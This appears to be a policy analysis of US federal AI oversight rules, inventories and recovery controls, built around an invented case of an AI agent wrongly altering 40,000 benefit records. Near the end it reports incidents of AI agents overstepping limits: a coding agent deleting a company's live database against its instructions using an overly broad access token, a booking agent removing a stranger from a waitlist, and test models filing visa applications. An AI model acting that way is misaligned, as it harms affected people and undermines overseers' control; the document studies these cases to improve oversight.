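Most of the public evidence comes from AI use-case inventories, which agencies must publish each year. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), OMB combined the 2025 inventories into one file, last updated on April 14, 2026. The file contains 3,611 uses, and agencies labeled 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. It leaves out uses by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which don't have to submit inventories.

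*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tally of OMB's file, shows that three departments account for 86% of the high-impact uses: Veterans Affairs (VA) with 215, Justice with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. Health and Human Services lists 447 AI uses, more than any other agency, but labels only two high-impact.

The tally also covers the two safeguards closest to override and reversal:

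| Agencies' answer | Fail-safe | Appeal process |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 37 | 16 |
| In progress | 81 | 78 |
| Not applicable | 10 | 34 |
| Blank | 317 | 317 |

An agency can leave an answer blank without breaking the rules, because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and many of the 445 were pilots or still in development. Among the 128 uses with an answer, 29% had a fail-safe and about one in eight had an appeal process. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. These figures may leave out answers that agencies added around the April deadline.

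Even a complete entry reveals little about reversal. OMB asks nine questions about safeguards for each deployed high-impact use, but none covers whether a person can override the AI or whether the agency could undo what the AI has already done. The fail-safe and appeal questions are multiple choice, so an agency can answer "yes" without describing the mechanism.

### What agencies did about the deadline

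In April, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table combines those results with AI Analytics' counts and two later FedScoop reports, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) and *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

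| Agency | High-impact uses in OMB's file | What it published around or after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | Answers for its 90 deployed uses; it retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Justice | 114 | No update as of August |
| Homeland Security | 55 | An update in July |
| Energy | 29 | An update that removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses |
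| State | 3 | An update with no information on appeals for its two remaining uses |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | No update as of April |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | An update that removed the label from one use; its deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| NASA | 1 | An update showing unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |

The Commerce and Transportation departments also had no update in April. The General Services Administration published an inventory but didn't sort its uses by risk. The Labor Department listed one high-impact use and told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that didn't meet the standards.

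The Justice Department's silence matters because its tools can affect people's liberty. As of January, the FBI, part of the department, had nine deployed high-impact uses and had completed none of the requirements for them. Their fail-safes were still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. FedScoop reported that the department also lists PATTERN, a high-impact tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, as agentic AI.

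The inventories also lag behind practice. In August, the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 on its January list. The FBI plans to add the rest to its next annual inventory. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before Homeland Security listed it as deployed.

Homeland Security's July update filled in many blanks but also deleted information. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that an identity-checking app for travelers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE also deleted its answers for a license plate tool and moved the tool, which had been in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status. A certified pilot is exempt from the minimum practices, even if the tool works as before.

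The Transportation Security Administration labeled a screening tool high-impact but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being unable to travel or being detained.

### Waivers and retired tools

Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. OMB told them to publish a summary of each active waiver by April 3, 2026. This requirement covers the Defense Department, although the inventory requirement doesn't. In April, FedScoop described one active waiver, in which the Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department also labels the tool as not high-impact, in which case it wouldn't need a waiver.

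In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) reviewed four agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., expected no waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration didn't disclose whether they had any.

The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, but agencies can also avoid them more easily by dropping the high-impact label. An official only has to notify the agency's own chief AI officer in writing to do that, whereas agencies must renew a waiver every year.

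Agencies have also retired some high-impact tools. The State Department retired one that had been in a pilot, and Homeland Security retired three between January and July. One of those three was ICE's "Hurricane Score," in use since 2019, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade immigration authorities. Retiring it prevents new scores, but M-25-21 doesn't require ICE to revisit any decisions that relied on the old scores.

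The inventories don't show how many tools agencies stopped using for noncompliance, because OMB's form has a "retired" status but no field for the reason.

### How agencies decide that a tool isn't high-impact

Besides the 445 high-impact uses, the inventory lists 110 that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Brookings compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were classified as high-impact in 2025 and 32 lost their special status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision.

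Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called that test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI memo, said it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision when a person is also involved. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

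Friedler's test would be simpler to apply, but it would also cover minor tools, such as one that only retrieves an applicant's file. Homeland Security relied on a similar distinction when it removed the high-impact label from a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. But officers also use the database's facial recognition to detect fraud, and an officer who accepts a false match without checking further is effectively deciding the case on a search result.

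The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) believes an SBA pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans is high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers said it wasn't, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot wasn't in SBA's public inventory.

### OPM's test for hiring tools

OPM's August 2026 hiring memo gave agencies a more detailed way to apply the "principal basis" test. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, listed four uses that OPM generally doesn't consider high-impact:

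- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material;
- helping officials evaluate applicants;
- checking that files are complete before a job offer;
- analyzing hiring that has already finished.

OPM director Scott Kupor consulted OMB, but these are OPM's views, not OMB decisions. Each agency must still assess its own tools and document its conclusion.

Kupor tells agencies to identify what actually justified a decision, even if a person formally approved it. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 40 applicants for lack of experience, and an official approves all 40 rejections in ten minutes by copying the tool's reasons. The agency must treat that tool as high-impact. If the official instead reads each application and cites the work history that falls short, the tool generally isn't high-impact.

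Kupor's test partly addresses Quinn Anex-Ries's objection that influential tools could escape the safeguards, because it gives an auditor something to look for in the hiring file. But the agency applies the test to itself and may not notice if reviews become more superficial.

OPM also wants hiring to go faster. Its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says hiring takes 87 days on average and argues that unclear rules make staff afraid to use AI. That is a good reason to clarify the rules, but pressure to meet the government's 80-day target could encourage officials to skim the applications they are supposed to review independently.

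However the AI use is labeled, agencies must keep each hiring action auditable and make sure that using AI doesn't block existing ways to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered. An applicant may therefore be able to challenge a rejection even if M-25-21's appeal requirement doesn't apply.

### Are there enough people to oversee the AI?

Independent review takes staff time, and some agencies have lost many of their staff. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the U.S. Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rojas would have AI agents do the work and then report back to people.

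Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role." He would let them run without a person only at an agency with a strong risk management framework, a careful analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between internal and outside systems. Staff would also monitor the networks and tools continuously.

At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to CBP's chief information officer, supported keeping humans in the loop. He said the security threat from AI was real and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands over the gun is still responsible for what happens.

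Rojas's limits wouldn't prevent mistakes within an agent's assigned job, such as entering the wrong status for a farm loan. If people learn of a mistake only after the agent has acted, the agency needs a way to find and correct the affected records. Phogat's approach could catch the mistake earlier, but only if the reviewer has time to check, and someone who must approve 500 updates in a morning will probably miss it.

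M-25-21 doesn't let an agency drop oversight of high-impact AI just because it is short of staff, but the agency could try checking only samples or ask its chief AI officer for a waiver.

### Who can make an agency comply?

OMB has the broadest authority over the AI rules. It collects the inventories and waiver reports and can ask agencies for more information. Its budget role also gives agencies a reason to cooperate. But FedScoop's reports on the April deadline mention no penalty for the agencies that missed it.

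Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance, decides on waivers and can reclassify a tool as high-impact. This officer works for the agency that wants to use the AI. Langevin also found that some officers hold the post temporarily or alongside an unrelated job, with little support.

Authorizing officials can refuse to authorize an information system, or take it out of use by withdrawing its authorization to operate. But they don't rule on the AI use case, so they could authorize a secure system that offers no way to appeal an AI decision.

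Inspectors general are more independent. They investigate their own agency and publish recommendations, but they can't order the agency to adopt them. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) made six recommendations on AI, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. SBA agreed to all six, and the inspector general will close them once SBA shows that it has acted.

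The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. GAO recommended that SBA set up procedures to meet the reporting requirements. In May, after GAO's recommendation, a House committee advanced a bill that would require SBA to report on its AI use every year. If Congress passed it, SBA would have a legal duty that the Office of Management and Budget couldn't waive or rewrite.

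Members of the public have the least power under the AI rules because M-25-21 doesn't give them rights they can enforce in court. A person who wrongly loses a benefit may have a claim under the program's own statute, the Administrative Procedure Act or the Privacy Act's matching rule. But that person can't sue the agency for failing to build the fail-safe that M-25-21 requires. Kupor's hiring memo also creates no enforceable rights.

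### What OMB memos can and can't achieve

Friedler and Selbst (2025) give a fairly positive account of these rules in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. They call M-25-21 and its predecessor, M-24-10, "intermediate instruments" because the memos turn the broad principles in executive orders into procedures that agencies can follow.

Friedler and Selbst argue that a memo like M-24-10 has to be specific enough for agencies to act on and for OMB to check, but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. They emphasize that both M-24-10 and the Trump administration memo that replaced it bind agencies and require them to stop using AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices. The replacement gave less priority to bias and equity, but Friedler and Selbst take the continuity between the memos as evidence that the government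 needs such documents to function.

The same generality makes the memos hard to enforce. OMB can't write a separate rule for every tool, so it relies on each agency to decide what counts as high-impact, which oversight is suitable and when an appeal is appropriate. An agency that wrongly decides a tool isn't high-impact may never consider oversight or appeals. Friedler herself told FedScoop in April 2026 that the "principal basis" wording could be a loophole for officials who don't want the rules to cover their system.

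Langevin accepts that agencies need some freedom because a medical tool and a benefits tool carry different risks. But she worries that agencies also differ in money and expertise, so protection may depend on which agency a person deals with. The problem predates M-25-21. She cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies.

OMB can also easily replace its memos. M-24-10 lasted just over a year, so an agency that spent that time building an opt-out for rights-impacting AI was soon no longer required to have one.

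### What auditors find when they check recovery plans

Contingency plans get a more regular outside check than AI safeguards do. FISMA requires each agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, to independently evaluate the agency's information security program. Evaluators rate ten areas from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 counts as effective. An agency rated 2 in an area has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently.

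The Small Business Administration (SBA) inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gave the agency a 2 for contingency planning. FedScoop reported that the auditors found incomplete or nonexistent contingency plans. SBA also scored 2 for configuration management, which includes keeping earlier versions for rollback. It scored 2 for risk and asset management, partly because it hadn't consistently maintained its lists of hardware and software, which technicians need to restore systems reliably.

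The Small Business Administration (SBA) received the top rating, 5, for incident response. It may handle the first hours of a cyberattack well but still struggle to rebuild its systems afterward. SBA agreed to 17 new recommendations while still working on 13 from earlier reviews.

The auditors tested only some of SBA's systems, and one agency's results can't show how often recovery plans are missing or untested across the government. But SBA's problems with AI rules and recovery could both arise in the same incident. If its fraud model wrongly flagged several thousand loans, SBA's managers could say that M-25-21's appeal requirement didn't apply, while staff might have no complete plan for restoring the loan system's records.

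## What would the rules require after an AI agent wrongly changed 40,000 records?

An agency would learn how well its AI safeguards and recovery plans work together only when both had to deal with the same mistake. The case below is invented, but its numbers and the kind of system involved are ordinary. Under the rules, the agency would have a clean backup, a way to shut off the agent and perhaps an appeals process. But the rules don't clearly require the agency to be able to correct the agent's 40,000 changes without erasing work done by agency staff.

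A federal agency runs its own moderate-impact system for paying monthly benefits. It backs up the database every night at 2 a.m. An AI agent uses a valid account with permission to edit case records.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The nightly backup runs. It is the last one without errors. |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. to noon | The agent wrongly alters 40,000 records, about 222 a minute. |
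| Wednesday, 2 a.m. | The next backup copies the errors. |
| Wednesday evening | The monthly payments go out. |
| Thursday, 2 a.m. | Another backup copies the errors. |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | A caseworker discovers the problem. Since the last clean backup, staff have made 30,000 correct changes. |

Each of the agent's edits is wrong, but the database accepts them all and never slows down.

### Before the agent goes live

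Before connecting the agent, the agency must analyze the effects of the change under security control CM-4 and test it under CM-3(2). AC-6 limits the agent to the access its job requires. If the agency considers the agent a significant change, the authorizing official may have to reauthorize the system. M-25-21 advises agencies in a footnote to update their authorization processes to better suit AI, but doesn't require it.

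None of these provisions requires anyone to work out how to reverse a morning of wrong edits. AC-6 wouldn't block the agent's access to case records, because editing them is its job, and AC-6 doesn't limit how many edits the agent can make per hour. The agency could comply with CP-2 by planning only for outages and intruders.

### While the agent is running

Between 9 a.m. and noon, no default security control clearly requires anyone to intervene. CM-3 governs changes to the system and normally doesn't apply to case data. SI-10 requires input checks, which would catch a status that doesn't exist, but "ineligible" is a valid status. SI-7 requires the agency to look for unauthorized changes, and SI-4 requires it to look for unauthorized use, but the agent is authorized.

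If the agency had set the optional safe mode, CP-12, to trigger once one account changed 500 records, the edits would have stopped after about two minutes.

### When a caseworker finds the error

By Thursday afternoon, the agent has been finished for 51 hours. Disabling its account prevents another bad run but doesn't correct any records.

The agency's next duties depend partly on whether officials classify the event as an incident. FISMA defines an incident to include anything that jeopardizes the integrity of information "without lawful authority," and changes made by an agent with valid permissions may not meet that test. The definition also includes violations of law and of security or acceptable-use policies. Wrongly cutting off thousands of people's benefits may well violate the law governing the program, so there is a decent argument that this is an incident. If it is, IR-4 requires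 the agency to contain it and recover.

The contingency controls raise a similar question, because CP-10 requires recovery only after a "disruption, compromise, or failure." Read narrowly, that phrase doesn't cover wrong records in a database that still works. CP-2(3), as reproduced by FedRAMP, has the agency plan to resume its work within a set time "of contingency plan activation." That period starts only when someone activates the plan, and a manager may see no reason to do so while the office is still operating.

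CP-2 requires the agency to update its contingency plan after problems in carrying out or testing it. If managers treat the 40,000 errors as a routine data correction and never activate the plan, this part of CP-2 doesn't require an update, and the agency may learn less from the errors.

### Why restoring the backup would make things worse

The agency has a clean backup, as CP-9 requires. If technicians load it over the live database, they will erase all 40,000 errors but also the 30,000 correct changes. Re-entering the correct changes at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours of staff time, assuming staff still had the letters, forms and phone notes the changes were based on.

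The restore would also discard 61 hours of data. If its recovery point objective is 24 hours, the agency would deliberately miss its own target by 37 hours on a system that was running normally.

Restoring the Tuesday copy could also cause duplicate payments. If the database records which payments have gone out, the copy won't include Wednesday's, and the system might make them again unless someone noticed.

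A point-in-time restore to 8:59 a.m. on Tuesday would barely help. If staff work at a steady pace from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., they would keep the about 1,300 changes from Tuesday's first hour and lose the other 28,700.

### What selective repair would need

The better approach is to correct only what the agent changed. Technicians would:

1. List every field the agent altered, with its value before and after.
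2. Compare those two values with the current one.
3. Where the field still contains the agent's value, put the earlier value back in a new transaction.
4. Where someone has edited the field since, send the case to a caseworker.
5. Look for later decisions that relied on the wrong value.

Suppose staff have since edited the same field in 3,000 of the 40,000 records. A script can correct the other 37,000. Going through the 3,000 by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours, far less than re-entering everything.

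Tuesday's backup can't supply the list in step 1. Comparing it with the live database would show the agent's and the staff's changes together, and the records may not show who made each one. The backup would also miss the first hour of Tuesday's work. If a caseworker raised a payment from $600 to $650 at 8:30 a.m. and the agent set it to zero an hour later, the backup would show $600 instead of $650.

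So the agency needs a log showing the account, time, old value and new value for each change, and on Thursday that log must still hold entries from 54 hours earlier. NIST's audit controls come close to requiring this. AU-3 requires log entries to show what happened, when, and who or what was involved, but not the old value. AU-3(1), which is in the moderate baseline, requires any further details the agency specifies, which could include the old and new values. The agency also decides which events to log under AU-2 and how long to keep the logs under AU-11.

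The log is much less useful if the agent shares an account with an employee. IA-2 requires the agency to identify each user and link that identity to programs working on the user's behalf. If the agent works under a caseworker's account, her name may appear on both her own edits and the agent's, and technicians would have to guess from the timing who made each edit.

No baseline control clearly requires the remaining pieces, such as a spare server for the old backup, a script that compares three values, or a rule for resolving conflicts. The agency also does not have to practice the repair. It could adopt CP-4(5), an optional enhancement for deliberately disrupting a system during a test. The test could put errors into a copy of the database and time the cleanup.

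### If the agent decides who is eligible

Suppose the agent was rechecking eligibility for benefits, read yearly incomes as monthly ones, and marked 40,000 people ineligible, so none of them got paid on Wednesday. OMB presumes that AI used to determine "continued eligibility for ongoing benefits" is high-impact, so M-25-21's minimum practices would apply.

The memo's pre-deployment requirements are the most likely to prevent the damage. The agency must test the agent, prepare plans to reduce its risks and describe in the impact assessment how it would mitigate any negative impacts it anticipates. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the agent must review that assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments. The reviewer could ask what happens if the agent wrongly cuts off thousands of people the day before payday. But the reviewer can't block the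 project, and the agency only has to plan for the harms it anticipates.

While the agent is running, the agency must have suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe. The 500-record limit would be an obvious fail-safe. With it, the agency would have had to repay a few hundred people instead of 40,000.

After the error is discovered, people must have access to human review and appeal, when appropriate. If all 40,000 appealed and each case took 15 minutes, staff would need 10,000 hours. Vought also wants remedy processes to avoid "unnecessary burdens on the individual." An agency that knew about the mistake and still waited for 40,000 appeals would have trouble meeting that standard. Correcting all the records at once would fit it better, though the clause doesn't require that.

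The memo's call for traceability doesn't settle the matter either. The memo explains the word only once, in a passage on agencies' AI strategies, where it refers to tracking the datasets used for AI, which is different from logging what an agent did to people's records.

The older matching rule could have given more protection. If the AI agent had relied on a covered comparison with another agency's wage data, the agency would usually have had to wait 30 days before stopping anyone's payments. Wednesday's payments would then have gone out as normal, and the error would have been discovered on Thursday, before any payments stopped.

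### If the agent merges duplicate records

Now suppose the agent was merging duplicate records and wrongly treated people with the same name and birth date as the same person. In each of 20,000 pairs, it copied details into one record and closed the other, altering 40,000 records in all. On Wednesday, 20,000 people missed a payment.

The security controls apply as before, but M-25-21's protections may not. The agency could argue that the agent only matched pairs of records, so its output wasn't a principal basis for any decision about benefits.

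That argument works if the agent proposes merges and a person properly checks each one. It is much weaker here because nobody made any further decision between the merge and the missed payment. The memo also says that risks can arise when AI "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action," but that passage describes sources of risk and doesn't widen the definition of high-impact AI.

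The agency first decides whether merging records falls within the presumed high-impact categories. If the agency decides it does not, it needn't notify its chief AI officer in writing. If the merges aren't labeled high-impact, M-25-21 doesn't require a fail-safe or an appeals process for them.

The agent with the weaker safeguards could also do the damage that takes longer to repair, because wrong merges are harder to undo than wrong eligibility decisions. Technicians can fix an eligibility status by changing one field back, but to separate two merged people they have to work out which address, bank account and payment history belong to each person, then sort any documents that staff have added since Tuesday. Someone who calls about a missing payment may find that the office has only the other person's active record.

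### Real agents that did things they couldn't undo

An AI agent with permission to do something can't always reverse it. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), described an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

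The booking software let the agent remove the other customer from the waitlist but not put them back, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The customer could rejoin only at the back, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened. The Next Web reports that the agent removed the customer before its user asked about moving up the list, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked first.

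Before an agency lets an AI agent close applications, it should check that someone can reopen them with their original filing dates. Otherwise, an applicant might lose their place in line.

In the second case, in April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the whole live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked.

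PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it far more access than the work needed. Railway's programming interface accepted the token and deleted the data at once, whereas a customer who deleted the same data on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

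TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full.

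Railway now delays deletions made through its interface by 48 hours too. That makes sense for deletions, which people tend to notice quickly. In the invented benefits case, though, the 48-hour window for even the agent's last edit would have closed at noon on Thursday, three hours before anyone knew there was a problem.

### The agent had permission

The benefits case shows six gaps in the rules, though a defender of the current controls has a reasonable reply to each. The most basic gap is that many security controls are designed to catch people or programs acting without permission, but this agent had permission to change the records and changed them wrongly.

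AC-6, the least-privilege control, helps when an agent has a narrow job, but not much when its job is to change statuses. Under AC-6, the agency could let the agent only propose a new status for a caseworker to save, or let it edit only one program's records. Any change beyond those limits would be unauthorized, and the usual detection and incident controls would apply.

### The database had already committed the changes

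All 40,000 of the agent's changes were finished transactions, and ordinary crash recovery, which is probably enough for CP-10(2), cancels only unfinished ones.

An agency could interpret "transaction recovery" more broadly, since NIST doesn't define its limits. It could keep its journals for a month, log old and new values under AU-3(1) and prepare scripts that reverse a chosen account's changes. Its security plan would then cover everything needed for selective repair. But an agency that planned only for crash recovery could also pass its assessment, so selective repair depends on the agency choosing to do more than the minimum.

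### No rule is stricter for actions that are hard to reverse

Agencies rate systems by potential harm under FIPS 199, sort changes by type under CM-3 and classify AI uses by their effect on people under M-25-21. None of these has a stricter tier for actions that are hard to reverse.

Arguably, a competent risk assessment should already consider reversibility, because irreversible actions cause more harm. The agency could then adopt AC-3(2), an optional enhancement that requires two people to approve actions the agency selects.

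The agent's edits didn't look irreversible. On Tuesday morning, a caseworker could have corrected any one of the eligibility decisions in seconds. The edits became hard to reverse because there were 40,000 of them and two days of other work had been added on top. An assessor who considered a single edit would probably rate it as low risk.

### The agency decides what needs approval

An agency that left bulk edits to case records off its list of controlled changes could comply with CM-3 throughout Tuesday morning.

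NIST has good reason to leave the list open, because the same catalog has to work for payroll, weather satellites and benefits. An agency could close the gap by adding "any automated change to more than 1,000 records" to its list. This slightly stretches CM-3, which covers changes to the system rather than to its records, but nothing prevents it. The authorizing official can also reject a list that seems too short. However, someone has to think of bulk edits before an AI agent makes them, and an assessor who checks whether staff follow the list may never question what is on it.

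### The effects had left the system

Even repairing every record on Thursday would be too late for anyone who needed the money for rent on Wednesday night. It also wouldn't recall letters already mailed or correct the copies other agencies had received.

One could argue that computer security controls were never meant to do this. The program's law may require the agency to pay what it owes, and people can appeal, but both remedies come after the harm.

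A pause before an entry takes effect can prevent the harm. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's AI models filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. None had been processed when reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the department could still discard them before anyone acted on them. The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures with a reporting mandate (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Reporting helps officials learn of such incidents but doesn't reverse them.

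The benefits agency had more than a day between the agent's last edit and the payments. If someone had compared Wednesday's payment list with the previous month's, the missing names would have been hard to overlook. SI-15, the control for checking a program's output against what the agency expects, would cover that comparison. It is not in any baseline, so it would apply only if the agency chose to adopt it.

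### The agent was faster than any reviewer

If each reviewer spends 30 seconds on a record, the agency would need 111 reviewers to keep up with this agent. Other agents may work much faster. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by a coding agent. At that pace, 40,000 changes would take about 86 seconds.

Reviewers don't have to check every change. Since every change was wrong, a reviewer who carefully checked one changed record after five minutes could have stopped the agent at about 1,100 changes. M-25-21 already calls for periodic human review of high-impact AI where feasible, and an agency could schedule the first review five minutes after the agent starts.

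Sampling is less reliable when errors are rare. If only 2% of the changes had been wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained no errors about two times in three. The agency could hold the agent's work in batches and release each batch after checking a larger sample. This would slow the agent but still leave it much faster than a person.

### Which provisions reach this case

The table assumes a moderate-impact system and no tailoring. "Eligibility" and "merging" refer to the two versions of the case.

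| Provision | Binding? | What it can reverse | Does it reach this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2(3), earlier configurations | Yes | The agent's own settings, if the agency saved them | Not the 40,000 records |
| CM-3, change approval | Yes, for changes the agency lists | Nothing; it can prevent a change | Only if the list includes bulk edits |
| AC-6, limited access | Yes | Nothing; it narrows what the agent can do | Partly, because the agent needs to edit records |
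| AU-3(1), extra log details | Yes, but the agency chooses the details | Nothing directly; it can show what to reverse | Yes, if the agency logs old and new values |
| CP-9, backups | Yes | The whole database | Yes, but a full restore erases 30,000 correct changes |
| CP-10, recovery to a known state | Yes | The system, after a disruption, compromise or failure | Only on the wide reading of those words |
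| CP-10(2), transaction recovery | Yes | Unfinished transactions | Not clearly, because the changes were finished |
| CP-12, safe mode | No | Nothing; it can stop the run early | Only if the agency adopts it |
| M-25-21, fail-safe | Yes for high-impact AI, when practicable | Nothing; it limits harm | Eligibility, yes; merging, arguably not |
| M-25-21, review and appeal | Yes for high-impact AI, when appropriate | Individual decisions | Eligibility, one person at a time; merging, arguably not |
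| Privacy Act matching rule | Yes, by statute | Nothing; it delays the harm | Only if the agent relied on a covered match |
| FedRAMP 20x recovery indicators | Yes, for certified providers | The provider's own service | No, because the agency runs this system itself |

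## What would the guidance written for AI agents add?

NIST and OMB wrote most of the rules in the benefits case before agencies had to consider AI agents. Newer guidance written for agents would help the benefits agency decide what its agent may do without approval and find out afterward which records the agent changed. It offers much less help with correcting those records. The guidance doesn't bind US agencies, and NIST's planned controls for agents are behind schedule.

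### Approval for actions that are hard to reverse

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The two US agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA).

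The guidance for AI agents recommends that a person approve an agent's high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. It also recommends approval or review wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, so the agent can't exempt itself.

The six agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. FIPS 199, CM-3 and M-25-21 have no stricter tier for actions that are hard to reverse, so this would be new. A benefits agency's list might look like this:

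| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for a caseworker | The caseworker deletes the draft | None beyond the usual check |
| Correct one address | Staff change it back once they notice | Log the old and new values |
| Change 1,000 eligibility statuses | Staff have to separate the errors from later work | A person checks a sample before the changes take effect |
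| Send a payment | The recipient may have spent the money | A person approves it first |
| Delete a backup | Nobody may be able to restore it | Two people approve it first |

The advice doesn't cover the number of actions, so an agency could classify "change a status" as a single, easily reversed action and leave out the third row. The agency would then have no approval step for the agent's 40,000 edits.

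### Rolling back the agent and tracing its work

The six agencies also recommend keeping versions of an agent so that staff can return it to "known-good agent behaviours" if it becomes unpredictable. This advice calls for a working rollback mechanism, while CM-2(3) only requires an agency to keep the old files.

Restoring an agent's behavior may be harder than restoring its files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings. After a rollback, the benefits agency would probably want to test the restored agent on a few hundred old cases with known answers before letting it edit records again.

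The advice on reversing the agent's work is much less detailed. The six agencies list "auditing and reversibility following task execution" among the points where people should have control, but don't explain how to make a finished task reversible. They tell organizations to test procedures for recovering from "agent compromise," a term that doesn't clearly cover mistakes an agent makes when no attacker is involved.

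Their advice on identity and logs would be more useful to technicians trying to repair records selectively. Each agent should have its own identity and its own cryptographic keys, the secret codes it uses to prove that identity. The agent should be unable to write to the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete them. Technicians could then separate the agent's edits from a caseworker's and trust that the agent hadn't altered the log of those edits.

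They would still need the old value of each field, which the advice doesn't specifically ask organizations to log. Agents' logs can also be huge and repetitive. If several agents work on the same task, the logs may not clearly show which one caused a wrong entry.

### Stopping an agent that has no doubts

The six agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person by default when a situation is uncertain. That would help if the benefits agent found an income figure that wasn't marked as monthly or yearly, but not if it confidently read every yearly income as a monthly one.

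Monitoring from outside the agent could catch that error. The six agencies suggest comparing an agent's behavior with its normal pattern, then alerting staff or pausing the agent when its behavior looks unusual. If eligibility checks normally find 3% of people ineligible and the agent's first 200 checks find everyone ineligible, a monitor could pause the agent in about a minute. The agencies also suggest limiting an agent's speed and automatically reducing its permissions if it behaves unexpectedly.

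### Low-risk tasks only

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." An agency that followed this advice wouldn't let an agent cut off anyone's benefits, so it would avoid the problem. The directorate and its partners also suggest that organizations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of automating it.

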